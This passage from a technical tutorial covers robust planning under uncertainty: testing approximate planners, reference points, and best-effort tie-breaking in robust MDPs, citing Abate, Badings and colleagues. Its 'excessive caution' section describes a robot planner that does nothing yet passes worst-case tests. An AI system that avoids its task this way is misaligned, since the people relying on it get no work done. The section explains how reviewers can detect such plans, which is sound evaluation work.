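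Testing the approximate planner at several problem sizes gives more information than testing it at one. If it falls short of the optimum by 1%, 3% and 9% as the problem grows, the shortfall will probably be larger still at full size. Even a steady 1% shortfall doesn't guarantee 1% at full size, because some difficulties, such as a rare combination of events, may appear only in the full problem.

### Look for excessive caution

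A robot that never moves could pass all the tests so far. A reviewer should therefore compare the plan with doing nothing, and report how often the plan completes the task as well as its worst-case return.

If the plan does almost nothing, the certificate's weights can help explain why. In the route example, H3 has no weight, so removing it doesn't change the guaranteed return. Removing H1 raises the guarantee from 3.75 to 6, and removing H2 raises it to 10. If a very improbable hypothesis has this much influence, the reviewer should check whether it is realistic before accepting such a cautious plan.

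The reviewer should also try several reference points. If the reference is Route A or Route B, the maximin plan is to take that same route, which scores 0. If it is Route C, the plan is the usual mixture of A and B, which gains at least 0.75 over Route C under every hypothesis. A score of 0 therefore means only that no plan beats the reference under every hypothesis, not that the plan is safe. A robot can score 0 by staying still if the reference is the starting state, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried.

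### Choose among equally robust plans

Two plans can have the same worst case even though one is clearly better, as with Routes C and D earlier. For instance, if one possible maze has no solution, every policy may have a worst-case return of 0. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study such ties when the transition probabilities are uncertain. They call a policy best-effort if no other policy does at least as well under every possible set of transition probabilities and better under at least one.

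In their example, an agent waits in one state and wants to reach another, which gives a reward of 1 per step. Action 1 gets it there with an unknown probability $\xi$ between 0 and 0.5, while action 2 doubles that probability. The worst case for both actions is $\xi = 0$, which gives a return of 0, so a robust planner may choose either. But action 2 is better for every other value. At $\xi = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, always choosing action 2 returns 6.2 and always choosing action 1 returns 4.5. (One figure caption names action 1 as best-effort, but the text and equations show that it is action 2.)

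Abate and colleagues prove that some policy is both best-effort and optimal in the worst case if the uncertainty is s-rectangular. Their algorithm finds one in stages:

1. Find the policies with the best worst-case return.
2. If several remain, keep those with the highest return under the most favourable transitions.
3. If several still remain, compare how quickly their returns change as the transitions move between the worst and best cases.

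The two-stage method was tested in a slippery gridworld where the robot could move in each direction with either of two actions. One action had a fixed chance of slipping, while the other's chance was uncertain but never higher. Both had the same worst case, but the uncertain one could slip less often, so only it was best-effort. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing MDPs, chose it in between 21% and 90% of states, depending largely on which action was listed first in the model. Adding the second stage raised this to 100%. With 10,000 states, the second stage added about 6 seconds to a run time of roughly 50 seconds.

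The third stage added less than 10% to the running time in tests with up to 900 states, but it may be impractical for larger problems. In the worst case, the number of operations grows as $|S|^4|A|$. With 10,000 states and 4 actions, that is 4 × 10¹⁶ operations, which would take more than a year at a billion per second.

These results cover uncertain transitions. For a finite list of reward functions, the second linear program described earlier also breaks such ties. It can maximise the mean return over the posterior instead of the sum of the returns, provided that every reward function has nonzero probability.

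Exact ties are rare when returns come from simulation. If two plans have estimated worst cases of 3.75 and 3.70, each with a standard error of 0.1, the difference gives the reviewer little reason to prefer the first. If the second has a much higher mean return, it is the better choice.
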